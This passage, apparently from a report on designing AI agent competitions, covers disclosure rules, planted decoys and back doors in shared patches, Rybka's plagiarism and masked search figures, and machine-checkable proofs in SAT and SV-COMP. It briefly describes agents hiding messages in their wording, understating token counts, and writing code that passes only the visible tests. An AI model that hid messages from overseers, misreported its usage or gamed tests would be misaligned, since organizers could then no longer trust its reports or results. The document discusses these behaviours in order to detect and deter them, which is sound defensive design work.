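If agents are supposed to work in teams, disclosure is the better rule. Organizers could ask each team to submit something like a bridge convention card before the event, and ban messages that need a private key. The disclosure rule should also cover conventions that agents developed in training, as Law 40 of bridge does for partners who never discussed theirs. Developers may not know about these conventions, so organizers can't rely on the card alone. They could also have another model reword the agents' messages without changing their plain meaning, then replay the task. A large drop in the score would suggest that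 the wording carried a hidden message, although the rewording could also have lost a legitimate detail.

Organizers could also assign each agent random partners from other teams' entries. A private code is useless with a partner who doesn't know it, so developers would have to build agents that communicate in ways unfamiliar agents can understand. But such a contest no longer measures how well agents work together after practicing as a group, which may be what users of a multi-agent system most want to know.

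## Deciding who must reveal their methods, and when

Bridge players must explain their agreements to their opponents during the contest. Most other contests require less disclosure, and an organizer can choose who sees an entrant's method and when.

| Who sees the method | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the team | Never | Commercial models on the ARC Prize leaderboard |
| The judges | On demand | World Computer Chess Championship |
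| Everyone | After the contest | AI Cyber Challenge |
| Everyone | Partway through | MATLAB programming contests |
| Rivals | As soon as an entrant submits it | Cyber Grand Challenge final |

While a contest is running, rivals can copy a method, improve on it or look for a way to beat it. Once the ranking is final, they can only use it to prepare for the next contest.

### An experiment on when to disclose

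The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) gave 733 volunteers two weeks to work on a problem from Harvard Medical School. Their programs had to identify the gene segments that made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences, and the score combined accuracy and speed. The researchers ranked the volunteers by TopCoder rating and randomly assigned one person from each successive set of three to each of three groups, so that the groups had similar skill.

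In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In the open group, all members could see the full code of every submission immediately. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second. Everyone could see the scores and ranking within their own group.

In the closed group, the top five entrants shared $1,000 each week, with $500 for first place. The open group had the same budget, but its top five shared only half of it. The other half went to the people whose code they had built on, based on the top five's own statements of how much they had used. These statements didn't affect their prizes for placing, but an entrant who also hoped for money from the half set aside for reused code had a small reason to understate other people's contributions.

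| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Submissions per active participant | 6.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of final scores | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

(The paper prints 3.9 submissions per participant for the open group, but 99 divided by 33 is 3.0.)

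Participants in the open group reported working less, an average of 10.0 hours compared with 14.1 in the closed group, though only 60% answered the survey. If the others worked similar hours, the open group worked about half as many hours in total. The effect on how many people entered is less certain. Boudreau and Lakhani call it significant, and more so after adjusting for skill, but without that adjustment, a difference as large as the one they found (33 entrants in the open group and 46 in the closed group) would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

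Even so, the open group produced the best program. Of its 33 active members, 30 read other people's submissions, opening 34 each on average. More than 40 others read code without submitting any. Disclosure seems to have helped mainly the strongest entrants, since the open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's.

To measure variety, three experts recorded which of ten basic techniques each submission used, and counted each distinct combination as an approach. The open group tried fewer approaches partly because it made fewer submissions. It produced new approaches at a higher rate, about one every five submissions compared with one every twelve in the closed group. But individual participants in the open group also tried fewer approaches, 1.67 on average compared with 1.96, and the group's submissions were more concentrated on a few approaches. Every submission in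 the open group used an approach whose best score was above the median for all approaches. This comparison somewhat favors the open group, because its own high scores helped determine which approaches ranked above the median.

The experiment has two important weaknesses. First, each rule was tested on only one group, and in an open group a single good program can raise many people's scores, so one talented participant could explain much of the difference in performance. The mixed group fell between the other two on entry, submissions, variety and best score, though, which makes a fluke less likely. Second, the open group had smaller prizes for the top places, so the drop in effort might come from the split prize money as well as from the exposure of code.

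Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that open contests generally perform better. They suggest early disclosure for problems where people already know a good approach, and later disclosure where trying many approaches is valuable. The mixed rule looks like a good compromise for an organizer who is unsure, since it kept most of the closed group's variety and raised the best score by 12 points. However, it was included to check the main comparison, and one group can't establish that it works.

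### Tweaks and leaps in the MATLAB contests

MathWorks, which makes the programming language MATLAB, ran a series of web contests that combined closed and open stages. Gulley's *Patterns of Innovation* describes the early ones, in which everyone could see all code and scores at all times. Anyone could change a few lines of somebody else's program and resubmit it under their own name, and the website tracked where it came from.

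By 2005 the contests began with hidden stages. Poh (2005), in *MATLAB Programming Contest*, announced three for that May's contest, in which entrants programmed ants to carry sugar to their anthills:

- **Darkness**, about one day. Entrants could see neither code nor scores.
- **Twilight**, until Friday evening. They could see scores but not code.
- **Daylight**, the last five days. They could see both.

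The organizers gave small prizes, such as caps, to the leaders of the hidden stages. When the daylight stage began, one of the top entrants looked at three leading programs, including his own, and found that each had a different style. This fits the TopCoder result that people explore more approaches when they can't see each other's work.

*In Praise of Tweaking* (Gulley, 2004) divides the improvements in the open contests into two kinds. A *leap* is a new approach that greatly improves the score. A *tweak* is a small change to an existing program, such as replacing a list of ten numbers with a shorter expression that runs faster. Entrants can make a tweak without understanding the algorithm, and even a tiny gain puts their name at the top of the ranking. After a leap, many people usually tweak the new leader until somebody finds another leap. In a contest about the shapes of molecules, 90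 programs held the lead in turn, and consecutive leaders often differed by only a single line.

Entrants complained about tweaking more than anything else, but Gulley thinks it also kept them coming back. He argues that arguments over credit stayed manageable partly because the contests offered no valuable prizes: "An enterprise held together by reputation is easily damaged by cash." He was judging his own contest, however, and had no version with large prizes to compare it with. TopCoder's open group did have cash prizes and still shared code productively, but its rules required everyone to share.

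Open code also let everyone fit the same program to the same hidden tests. Near the end of the 2005 contest, nobody had improved the leading program's result for more than two days, although people kept making it faster. The program contained a line that drew five random numbers and threw them away, which changed its later random choices to ones that happened to suit the tests. Jan Langer found this trick, tried drawing other quantities of numbers, and got scores of up to about 23,500 instead of 18,500, where lower is better. The organizers responded with two extra prizes, one for the first improvement in the result and one for the best program on a new set of tests. About an hour later, another entrant was congratulating the winner of the prize for improving the result.

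Tweaking also made programs harder to read, whether or not anyone meant to hide anything. Langer was impressed that other people had cut his program's running time from 160 seconds to 77, but said it no longer looked as nice.

Some entrants did disguise their code, however. *Deobfusctor* (Helsen, 2006) provides a tool for making another contest's submissions readable again. Helsen explains that some people had renamed variables and put many commands on one line, in other people's code as well as their own. Rivals could still copy and resubmit a disguised program but would have found it harder to improve. Helsen doesn't count the disguised entries, so this shows only that an open-code rule doesn't guarantee readable code.

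An entrant can also hide a method by submitting it late. Boudreau and Lakhani note that people in their open group might have delayed submissions to avoid revealing their work, even though this meant going without feedback. In the 2005 MATLAB contest, entrants worried about rivals copying their programs just before the deadline. One entrant suggested hiding each program's code until the server had scored it, but wondered if this fit the open-source spirit.

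### Decoys and back doors in shared patches

In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, rivals could copy disclosed code or use it to plan attacks. Each system could download the repaired programs and network filters that its opponents had submitted in the previous round. The one-round downtime that made repairs such a disadvantage was meant to give rivals time to study them.

The organizers wanted teams to look for flaws that rivals' repairs had introduced by mistake. Price and colleagues found no case in which a team successfully exploited one, but they did find two kinds of flaw that teams had added on purpose, knowing that opponents would examine the code.

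One team put a decoy in most of its repaired programs. The decoy looked like an easy-to-attack flaw, but an attacker could never reach it on the contest's machines. Several opponents built useless attacks against it. Price and colleagues call the decoy an effective security countermeasure.

Several teams also added *back doors* to their repaired programs, hidden ways to break in that only their own systems were meant to be able to use. If a rival copied the repair, the original team could attack the copy. The organizers expected this because some teams had told them before the event that they were worried about rivals copying their repairs. No team used a rival's program that contained a back door. Price and colleagues say that back doors discourage copying, but the final can't show whether they did, since some teams might never have planned to copy.

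Team Shellphish used all of these defenses in its repaired programs: code meant to confuse or stall rivals' analysis tools, false weaknesses, and a back door to guard against copying. The anti-analysis code also broke the live visualization of some programs at the public event. An entrant usually can't tell whether a rival, a judge or a spectator is running its program, so a defense aimed at one can easily affect the others.

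A back door might be a sensible defense in this contest, but it would be a serious new flaw in a repair for real software. The organizers wanted systems that industry could readily adopt, but their disclosure rule gave teams a reason to build something no customer would want. The teams' responses also made the repairs less useful for studying how an automated system fixes flaws.

The argument for sharing patches is still reasonable. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which ran the 2016 DEF CON hacking contest, adopted the same format for teams of people. The group explained that outsiders routinely analyze patches for ordinary software to learn what they fix, so secrecy offers little protection. It also allowed copying, and gave the example of a team taking a rival's patch because it is smaller and faster. Unlike in the contest, though, the people who study patches for ordinary software are not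 usually all competing with the author for the same prize.

The Cyber Grand Challenge also required competitors to disclose their software to the judges. Thompson and Vidas (2018) describe a system for checking the submitted software for attempts to subvert the contest. Because the prizes totaled up to $6.75 million, both the government and the competitors wanted evidence that the winners had followed the rules. The judges could have checked the code without showing it to any rival.

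### Rybka and the originality rule

Computer chess relied on disclosure to judges. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which runs the World Computer Chess Championship, required every program to be its entrants' original work. Teams that used other people's game-playing code had to name the authors or the source. The tournament director could demand a listing of all game-related code and exclude a program that was too similar to another, such as one that played nearly all the same moves.

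In June, *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships* (Levy, 2011) announced that the executive of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA) had ruled 5–0 against Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka. The executive found that he had plagiarized two other programs, Crafty and Fruit, and had broken the originality rule in five championships from 2006 to 2010. The ICGA stripped Rybka of four titles, demanded the prize money back and banned Rajlich for life. According to Levy, Rajlich was repeatedly invited to defend himself, but his only response was an email denying that Rybka contained other people's game-playing code, with standard exceptions.

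People still disagree about the evidence. The investigators' report set code attributed to Rybka next to very similar code from Fruit. ChessBase's *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)* accepts that these comparisons looked highly incriminating, and that the verdict was certain if they were accurate. But it objects to the report's use of *piece-square tables*, which give each chess piece a value for each square it can stand on, as definitive evidence of copying. *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, reports that the investigation found the allegations to be true. Levy, the association's president, co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent review.

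Using another program's ideas can give similar results to copying its code. In ChessBase's *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part two)*, Rajlich says that ideas pass very naturally from one chess program to another, and that the improvement in top programs in 2005 was probably due to Fruit. A programmer who had learned from Fruit would probably write something similar. Judges need the source code, and preferably its development history, to tell learning from copying with much confidence.

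The investigation came five years after the first of the disputed tournaments. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Open letter to the ICGA about the Rybka-Fruit issue* records a better procedure proposed by rival programmers. Every entrant would give the association the exact program that played, for later analysis, and a statement of who had contributed to it. If there were justified suspicions, the author would have to show the source code to a small group in confidence. Storing the programs costs very little, and judges wouldn't have to work out years later which version had competed.

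The ethics commission of FIDE, the world chess federation, later objected to Rajlich's lifetime ban because the ban had no clear basis in the rules and he had not received enough procedural safeguards. The commission did not decide whether Rybka was plagiarized, because that question was outside its authority, according to a contributor quoted in *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*. Organizers should therefore put the penalties and the appeal procedure into the rules before the contest starts.

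### Masked search output

Rybka also disguised some of the information it showed users. While it searches, a chess program normally displays its *depth* (roughly how many moves ahead it has searched) and its *node count* (the number of positions it has examined). Other programmers can use these figures to work out how its search behaves.

In the forum thread *What Strelka tells about Rybka's nodecount and depth*, a programmer who had examined an early version of Rybka reports that it subtracted 2 from the depth before displaying it. Rybka also displayed a node count that was far too low, with made-up final digits that hid that the count would otherwise always have been a multiple of eight. Another contributor suggests that a programmer might lower the node count to make the search harder to understand, or to make the program look slow, which he says was popular with users.

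The masking was separate from the plagiarism case, and the originality rule did not require programs to display accurate figures. The masking also didn't work for long against determined rivals, who could study the program on their own computers. *Rybka 1.0 Beta Node Count Patch* offers a modification that removes the masking and shows the real figures.

Organizers of AI agent competitions often rely on entrants' own reports of how many tokens or tool calls they used, and an entrant could understate those figures as easily as Rybka understated its node count. The organizers' harness should measure any figures that affect a ranking or help readers understand a method.

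### Release terms in AI contests

Recent AI contests mostly have teams disclose their methods after the event. The AI Cyber Challenge required its finalists to release their systems as open source. Unlike in the earlier contest, teams did not attack one another's repairs, so they had much less reason to plant decoys. The rules also banned obfuscated custom models, because a team could have published all of its ordinary code while hiding the important parts of its method in a model that nobody could examine. Even without deliberate disguise, people can inspect a released model but can't read how it works, since its behavior depends on billions of numbers.

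The ARC Prize also awards prizes only to teams that publish their code. This has let later entrants build on earlier work, as AlexNot's developers did with NVARC's model. In a yearly contest, publishing code after one event works like early disclosure for the next. That helps the field progress, but a team that plans to return gives up part of its advantage.

Other contests share code while they are still running. OpenAI's Parameter Golf attracted many tweaks, just as the MATLAB contests did. In the Gemma 4 coding contest, some entrants voluntarily published working agents that others could build on. For organizers who only want to enforce one rule, a diagram like the one CAR-bench asks for may be enough, and it reveals much less than the code.

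A duty to publish methods affects who enters a contest. A company whose method is worth more than the prize will stay away or compete only for the ranking, as commercial developers do on the ARC leaderboard. Organizers who want those entrants can offer confidential review instead, but then other developers learn little from the contest.

### When disclosure reduces or increases hiding

An entrant has a reason to disguise its method when the expected loss from disclosure is larger than the cost of hiding:

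*p* × *L* > *c* + *d* × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that a rival uses what it sees, *L* is the resulting loss, *c* is the loss from the disguise itself, *d* is the chance that the organizers catch it and *F* is the penalty. Suppose a team thinks there is a 40% chance that rivals will use its method, which would lose it 5 points. A disguise that slows its program enough to lose half a point is then worthwhile, because it prevents an average loss of 2 points. A 10-point penalty with a 20% chance of detection would raise the expected loss from the disguise to 2.5 points and make it a bad idea.

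In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, rivals could use a repair against its author almost immediately. Decoys and back doors lowered the score only through the memory and processor time they used. The MATLAB contests had lower stakes and gave people credit for programs that others built on, and entrants shared a great deal of code. But they could still lose first place to a rival's tweak, and some disguised their programs.

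Waiting until the ranking is final to require disclosure removes most of the immediate loss from being copied, so it is the safest default for a contest with large prizes. If organizers want entrants to build on one another's work sooner, they should pay for contributions as well as for placing, as Boudreau and Lakhani did. They could also hold a closed stage first, award prizes for it and then open the code. Early entrants would then have less to lose from copying, because they would already have been paid.

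Under any of these rules, judges should receive the complete entry from the start. Organizers can store the exact version they score, with its source code and a list of outside contributions, and keep it confidential until the release date. They also need to check that the published version matches the stored one. Otherwise, an entrant could win with one program and release a cleaner or weaker one.

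## Requiring evidence that a machine can check

Judges who have an entrant's source code still need to check whether its answers are right. A simple program can do this if organizers require a certificate with every answer. The SAT Competition, a contest for programs called *SAT solvers*, has required certificates for more than a decade.

### Why a "no" is harder to check than a "yes"

A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can each be true or false. The formula is a list of *clauses*, which are conditions such as (*a* ∨ ¬*b*), meaning that *a* is true or *b* is false. The formula is *satisfiable* if some choice of values meets all the conditions. Engineers use solvers to look for faults in chip designs by writing a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the design can fail, so a wrong answer of "unsatisfiable" can let a faulty chip through.

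A solver that answers "satisfiable" also prints the values it found for the variables, and a checker only has to put them into each clause. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that no combination of values works, and 100 variables already allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Before solvers supplied proofs, organizers could expose a wrong "unsatisfiable" only if they had values that worked, usually from another solver. Under *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011), a wrong "unsatisfiable" led to disqualification only if somebody had already shown that the formula was satisfiable. On a formula that no other solver could solve, the wrong answer would have counted as a success.

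Wrong answers from SAT solvers were common. Philipp's *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Parallel SAT Solver Portfolios with Clause Sharing and Inprocessing* (2016) counts five solvers that gave incorrect results in the 2007 competition and three in 2009. Fleury's *SAT solvers* (2024) recounts that in 2010 three researchers tested solvers on randomly generated formulas and found errors in nearly all of the solvers. A contest could easily miss these errors. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015) describes a closed-source solver that competed outside the official ranking. Its developer discovered only after the event that it had called some satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable.

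### From an optional track to a requirement

| Competition | Proofs of unsatisfiability |
|---|---|
| 2007, 2009, 2011 | Voluntary |
| 2013 | Required in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas, in any of three formats |
| 2014 | Same requirement, with DRAT as the only format |
| 2020 | Required from every main-track entrant, still in DRAT |
| 2023 | Entrants can choose between proof checkers |
| 2026 | Entrants can choose between four verified checkers |

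The 2011 track for certified answers had no prizes and no official ranking. Very few developers had added proofs to their solvers by then, according to *Some thoughts about benchmarks for NMR* (2014). That changed in 2013, when a simpler format appeared that needed only a few extra lines of code. The organizers still accepted other formats that year, but every participant chose one from the same simple family, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), which announced DRAT as the single format. Philipp reports that the main track required DRAT proofs by 2016, and *Certified UNSAT* (2020) requires them from all main-track participants.

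The requirement and the easier format were introduced in the same year, so their effects can't be separated from the history alone. But few developers had submitted proofs even though they had been accepted since 2007, which suggests that allowing proofs was not enough by itself.

### A proof worked by hand

Heule and Biere (2014), in *Proofs for Satisfiability Problems*, use this formula with three variables:

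1. (¬b ∨ c)
2. (a ∨ c)
3. (¬a ∨ b)
4. (¬a ∨ ¬b)
5. (a ∨ ¬b)
6. (b ∨ ¬c)

A proof in DRAT is a list of clauses that the solver adds or deletes. The last one is the *empty clause*, a condition that nothing can meet. To check an added clause, the checker assumes it is false and applies *unit propagation*, which sets the remaining option in a clause to true whenever all the others are false. If this leads to a contradiction, the new clause follows from the others and the checker accepts it.

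The formula above has a proof with only two steps.

To verify the step that adds ¬b, the checker assumes the opposite, that *b* is true. Clause 4 then requires *a* to be false, but clause 5 requires *a* to be true. These requirements contradict each other, so the checker accepts ¬b as clause 7.

**The proof then adds the empty clause.** The checker has nothing to assume this time, so it starts from clause 7, which makes *b* false. Clause 3 then makes *a* false, and clause 6 makes *c* false. But clause 2 requires *a* or *c* to be true. This contradiction proves the formula is unsatisfiable.

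The first step is necessary because none of the original six clauses has just one option. Without that step, propagation would have nowhere to start, and the checker would reject a proof that contained only the empty clause, which only asserts the result.

DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The checker has a second, slightly longer test for these.

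### Why solvers adopted it

Modern solvers guess values, propagate them until they reach a contradiction, and record a clause that rules out the combination that failed. These clauses, in order, already form most of a proof. The developer only has to make the solver write each clause to a file as it is learned and note which clauses it later deletes to save memory. The deletion notes also help the checker, which has fewer clauses to search.

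Older *resolution* proofs required much more detail, because each new clause had to come with a list of the earlier clauses that produced it. In the example, the solver would have to record that ¬b came from clauses 4 and 5. Heule and Biere put the typical length of this list at about 400 clauses and estimate that logging the lists can multiply memory use by 100. The competition dropped resolution proofs because no participant in recent years had shown interest in them.

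DRAT leaves the links out, so the checker has to find them again. This puts the work on the organizers, who can write one good checker for everyone. That made sense for a contest that depended on volunteers to adapt dozens of solvers.

### What the rule caught

In the 2020 competition, 64 solvers entered the main track, counting different settings of the same program separately. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that six were disqualified for printing values that did not satisfy the formula. Another four wrote invalid proofs and had to move to the No-Limits track, which didn't require certificates. An answer with an invalid proof may still be right, since the error may be in the code that writes the proof, but without the rule nobody would have had a reason to look for the error.

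The requirement doesn't seem to have held back the best solvers that year. The No-Limits track also accepted closed-source programs, yet its top solvers were the same as the main track's. But only eight entries were submitted specifically to that track, so this was a weak test.

Hardware model checking, in which programs look for faults in circuit designs, gives a more encouraging result. According to *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025), eight programs produced certificates when one track of the contest introduced the requirement in 2024, and checking them took little extra time. The winner outperformed the previous best program, which had produced no certificates. This comparison doesn't show how fast the winner would have been without certificates, but the rule didn't prevent progress.

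### What the rule cost

Proofs that a machine can check may be too long for any person to read. A few runs in 2014 produced files of more than 100 gigabytes, the limit of the organizers' local storage. The competition later added a binary format that takes about a third of the space. Philipp also mentions a 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples from outside the contest.

Checking can also take longer than solving. A problem called Schur Number Five took just over 14 years of processor time to solve and 20.5 years to check. The 2020 competition gave solvers 5,000 seconds per formula and the checker 45,000. If the checker runs out of time, the formula counts as unsolved, so a solver can lose credit for a correct answer. Memory can be a problem too. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports crashes during checks of big proofs after the contest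 moved to machines with much less memory.

The most serious drawback of requiring DRAT proofs was that some good methods had no practical way to produce them. One was *symmetry breaking*, which avoids searching cases that are the same except for their labels. Suppose a solver has to put ten pigeons into nine holes, with at most one in each. If it has ruled out every arrangement with the first pigeon in hole 1, it doesn't need to try that pigeon in hole 2, because the holes are interchangeable. *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) reports that solvers using this technique won tracks in 2013 and 2016, but that the main track's proof requirement then excluded it.

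Symmetry breaking came back once researchers had developed suitable proofs. The symmetry-breaking tool BreakID won a special prize in 2023 with a more general proof system, but Anders, Codel and Heule (2026), in *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, describe that system as complicated to implement and its proofs as slow to check. Their own tool, Satsuma, can write a swap directly into the proof. For example, to justify the clause "pigeon 1 is not in hole 1," the proof specifies a swap of holes 1 and 2. The checker then confirms that this swap would turn any solution that violates the new clause into one that satisfies it.

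In 2026 a combination of Satsuma and the solver Kissat won the main track with 276 solved formulas, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post from the research group behind a rival solver. A combination of the two entered in 2025 without reaching the top three, so the proof format can't explain the win by itself, but the main track had earlier been closed to this approach for several years.

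When many copies of a solver work on the same formula and exchange clauses, organizers can't always merge their records into one valid DRAT proof. The parallel track was therefore exempt from the proof requirement in 2020, and it still requires evidence only for "satisfiable" answers. This leaves a large gap in the rule, because parallel solvers are the strongest. SAtRes reports that its program solved 300 formulas in the 2026 parallel track in a fifth of the main track's time limit.

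The group also entered a version that checks its own proofs while it runs, and it did much worse. This version also used a different solver internally, so checking probably explains only part of the difference. In separate tests on up to 1,216 processor cores, reported in SAtRes' *TACAS'26* (2026), similar checking added about 33% to the running time.

### When the checker becomes the standard

Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo (2020), in *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken*, generated 3,605 proofs with solvers from the 2018 main track and checked them against the official definition of DRAT. They found that 2,762 (77%) were invalid.

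The cause was two mistakes that canceled each other out. Many solvers recorded certain clauses as deleted but kept using them. The usual checkers ignored deletions of this kind, so the proofs passed. Nobody knows whether the problem started with the solvers or the checkers. It did not cause any wrong answers to be accepted, because the rules the checkers actually apply are also logically sound.

Developers had built their solvers to satisfy the scoring program rather than the written definition. Organizers should expect this and give entrants the exact checker before the contest. They should also have someone write a second checker from the definition alone, which would reveal any differences between the two early.

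A checker can also have errors that matter. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents that build checkers, reports that some widely used checkers accept "proofs" that satisfiable formulas are unsatisfiable. One such formula was (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y), which is true whenever *y* is. The best protection is a *verified* checker, a program with a mathematical proof of its own correctness.

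Verified checkers used to be too slow for DRAT. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues solved this in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* with a format called LRAT, which adds hints to each step listing the clauses the checker needs, in order. In the example above, the hint is "4, 5" for the first step and "7, 3, 6, 2" for the second. An ordinary fast program finds the hints, and a slow but verified one follows them. If the fast program makes a mistake, the verified one rejects the result.

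These hints resemble the links that made resolution proofs unpopular, but the organizers' software can now add them. Some solvers have since begun to write them directly, which Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) call a major challenge for their solver CaDiCaL. Their other solver, Kissat, still writes proofs in a simpler format that takes much longer to check.

### The current rules

SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) lists four verified checkers that main-track entrants can choose from, including one for the kind of swap that Satsuma uses. Under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a solver is disqualified if its proof fails the chosen checker. In 2020, it would only have been moved to another track. The stricter rule seems fair now that entrants can choose their checker and test against it beforehand.

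SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* describes an Experimental Track for methods that can't produce certificates yet. An entry there can win an award only if it outperforms one of the top three main-track solvers. This lets new methods enter without letting uncertified programs compete for the main prizes. CRIL, a French laboratory that hosts a contest for a related kind of solver, instead runs parallel tracks with and without certificates.

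Entrants still have little reason to write proofs that are quick to check, because checking time doesn't affect their score unless the checker times out. The 2025 organizers asked whether they should add a track that combines solving and checking time. This would reward developers for making proofs faster to check, which currently benefits only the organizers.

### Witnesses and penalties in SV-COMP

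SV-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify software, uses certificates and heavily penalizes wrong answers. Each tool decides whether a program can ever violate a stated rule, such as never reading outside its memory.

| Answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The program can break the rule" | +1 | −16 |
| "The program always obeys the rule" | +2 | −32 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

By the deduction formula given earlier, either answer gains points on average only if it is more than 94% (16/17) likely to be correct. This threshold is far stricter than the AI Cyber Challenge's accuracy multiplier. Developers have responded by making their verification tools cautious. The tools often answer "unknown" when a program uses features they can't handle, and some double-check an error before reporting it. CPAchecker, for example, has used another verifier, CBMC, to confirm the errors it finds.

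A tool generally gets full points only if it also supplies a *witness* that a separate program, called a validator, can confirm. For a violation, the witness describes a path through the program to the error. SV-COMP introduced violation witnesses first and added witnesses for correct programs about two years later. Correctness witnesses usually contain *invariants*, facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. Suppose a program starts with *x* = 0 and keeps adding 2, and the rule is that *x* must never equal 7. The invariant "*x* is even" proves that the program follows the rule. The validator checks that *x* is even at the start, that adding 2 keeps it even, and that 7 isn't even.

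A witness can leave much more work to its validator than a DRAT proof leaves to its checker. Many validators are themselves full verification tools, so they can sometimes prove an easy program correct even if the witness contains nothing useful. On a hard program, a validator might fail to confirm a good witness. Tools therefore do best when they produce witnesses that existing validators can handle, much as SAT developers wrote whatever proofs the usual checkers accepted.

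SV-COMP has typically given validators a tenth of the tool's time to confirm a violation, which gives developers a reason to describe the path to the violation in detail. The SAT Competition instead allows nine times as long for checking as for solving.

Certificates and penalties work best together. A certificate shows that an answer is right, but it can't discourage an entrant from flooding the checker with wrong answers. Penalties discourage this, but organizers can apply them only where they know or can find out the right answer.

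### Which agent tasks allow certificates

For AI agents, a certificate rule works if the organizers can state precisely what counts as success and a program can confirm it.

| Task | Evidence a machine can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | A formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Find a security flaw | An input that makes the program crash or leak data | Whether there are other flaws |
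| Make a schedule within a budget | The schedule | Whether a cheaper one exists |
| Show that no cheaper schedule exists | A proof of optimality | Whether the cost figures are right |
| Repair a program | A patch that stops known attacks and passes tests | What happens on untested inputs |
| Summarize research or give advice | Only details, such as whether a quotation is accurate | Whether the conclusions are sound |

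The two scheduling tasks differ in the same way as "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable." Anyone can add up a schedule's cost, but the total doesn't show that no cheaper schedule exists. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* found that the solver clasp had reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed. A contest that wants the best solution should either require a proof of optimality or score only the solution's quality and give no credit for claiming it is optimal.

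The checker also has to read the original problem, because an agent can correctly prove the wrong thing. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports that the solver Sundance, for example, ignores commands that limit how long an assumption applies. If a problem's only contradiction involves an assumption that no longer applies, Sundance answers "unsatisfiable" and supplies a valid proof for the wrong problem. For theorem-proving tasks, the organizers should write the formal statement, and the agent should supply only the proof.

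Organizers who want to require certificates can hold a trial round before making them mandatory, as the SAT Competition did. They should choose a format that entrants can produce from what their agents already do, and say in advance what happens when the checker runs out of time. They could also reward better checkers. The Confluence Competition (2026), a contest for another type of automated prover, ranks checkers by how many certificates they validate.

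Requiring machine-checkable evidence would do harm in tasks like research summaries. Agents would concentrate on checkable details and might avoid broad conclusions because those earn nothing. Such tasks need human judges or a different scorer.

### What a test suite fails to certify

Coding benchmarks usually accept a repair if it passes a set of tests. Tests can prove that a repair is wrong but not that it works, although people often treat a pass as proof. Anyone can rerun a failing test and see the error, just as anyone can check the values that a SAT solver prints for a satisfiable formula. A passing suite means only that nobody has found an error yet, like a solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" without a proof. Fleury puts testing at the lowest of six levels of trust, three levels below a proof that a verified checker has confirmed.

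If a program fails on a fraction *e* of inputs, it passes *n* randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so 300 passes in a row give about 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of inputs. That may be fine for a photo filter, but it is poor protection against attackers, who will look for the one input in a billion that makes the program fail. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second.

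Real test suites are also not random samples, because programmers write tests for the problems they think of. An agent that can see the tests may write code for exactly those cases. Faulty code can still pass both the tests and any added attacks, as the Claude Code patches described earlier did.

Organizers can narrow the gap by adding new tests after entrants submit their work, as the AI Cyber Challenge did with the teams' own attacks. They can also ask for a formal proof of one important property, such as that the program never reads outside its memory, even if proving the whole repair correct would be too hard. Experts should then review a random sample of the passing repairs to catch errors that the tests and proofs miss. If they reject 10 out of 50, the organizers can report that roughly a fifth of all passing repairs are probably wrong.

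## Rewarding readable reasoning and conduct

A certificate can confirm an answer without showing how an agent reached it. Organizers who want an agent's work to be easy to follow have to reward that separately, and it is harder to score. An entrant can write an explanation that reads well but has little to do with what its system did.

### A credit model that needed no explanation

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, the first public contest on this problem. It supplied records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit, with 23 facts about each. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

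Accounts of the task differ. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* says the goal was to build and explain a complicated *black box*, a model whose workings people can't follow, and that one team "did not follow the rules" and submitted a model that people could read directly. But FICO's announcement of the winners and NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* both say the challenge called for accurate, explainable models, a requirement that a readable model meets.

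The team was based at Duke University and included the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, explain how its model works. It sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, such as late payments. Within each group, every fact adds or subtracts points, and the total becomes a risk between 0 and 1. The model then combines the ten risks:

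overall risk = σ(*b* + α₁*r*₁ + … + α₁₀*r*₁₀)

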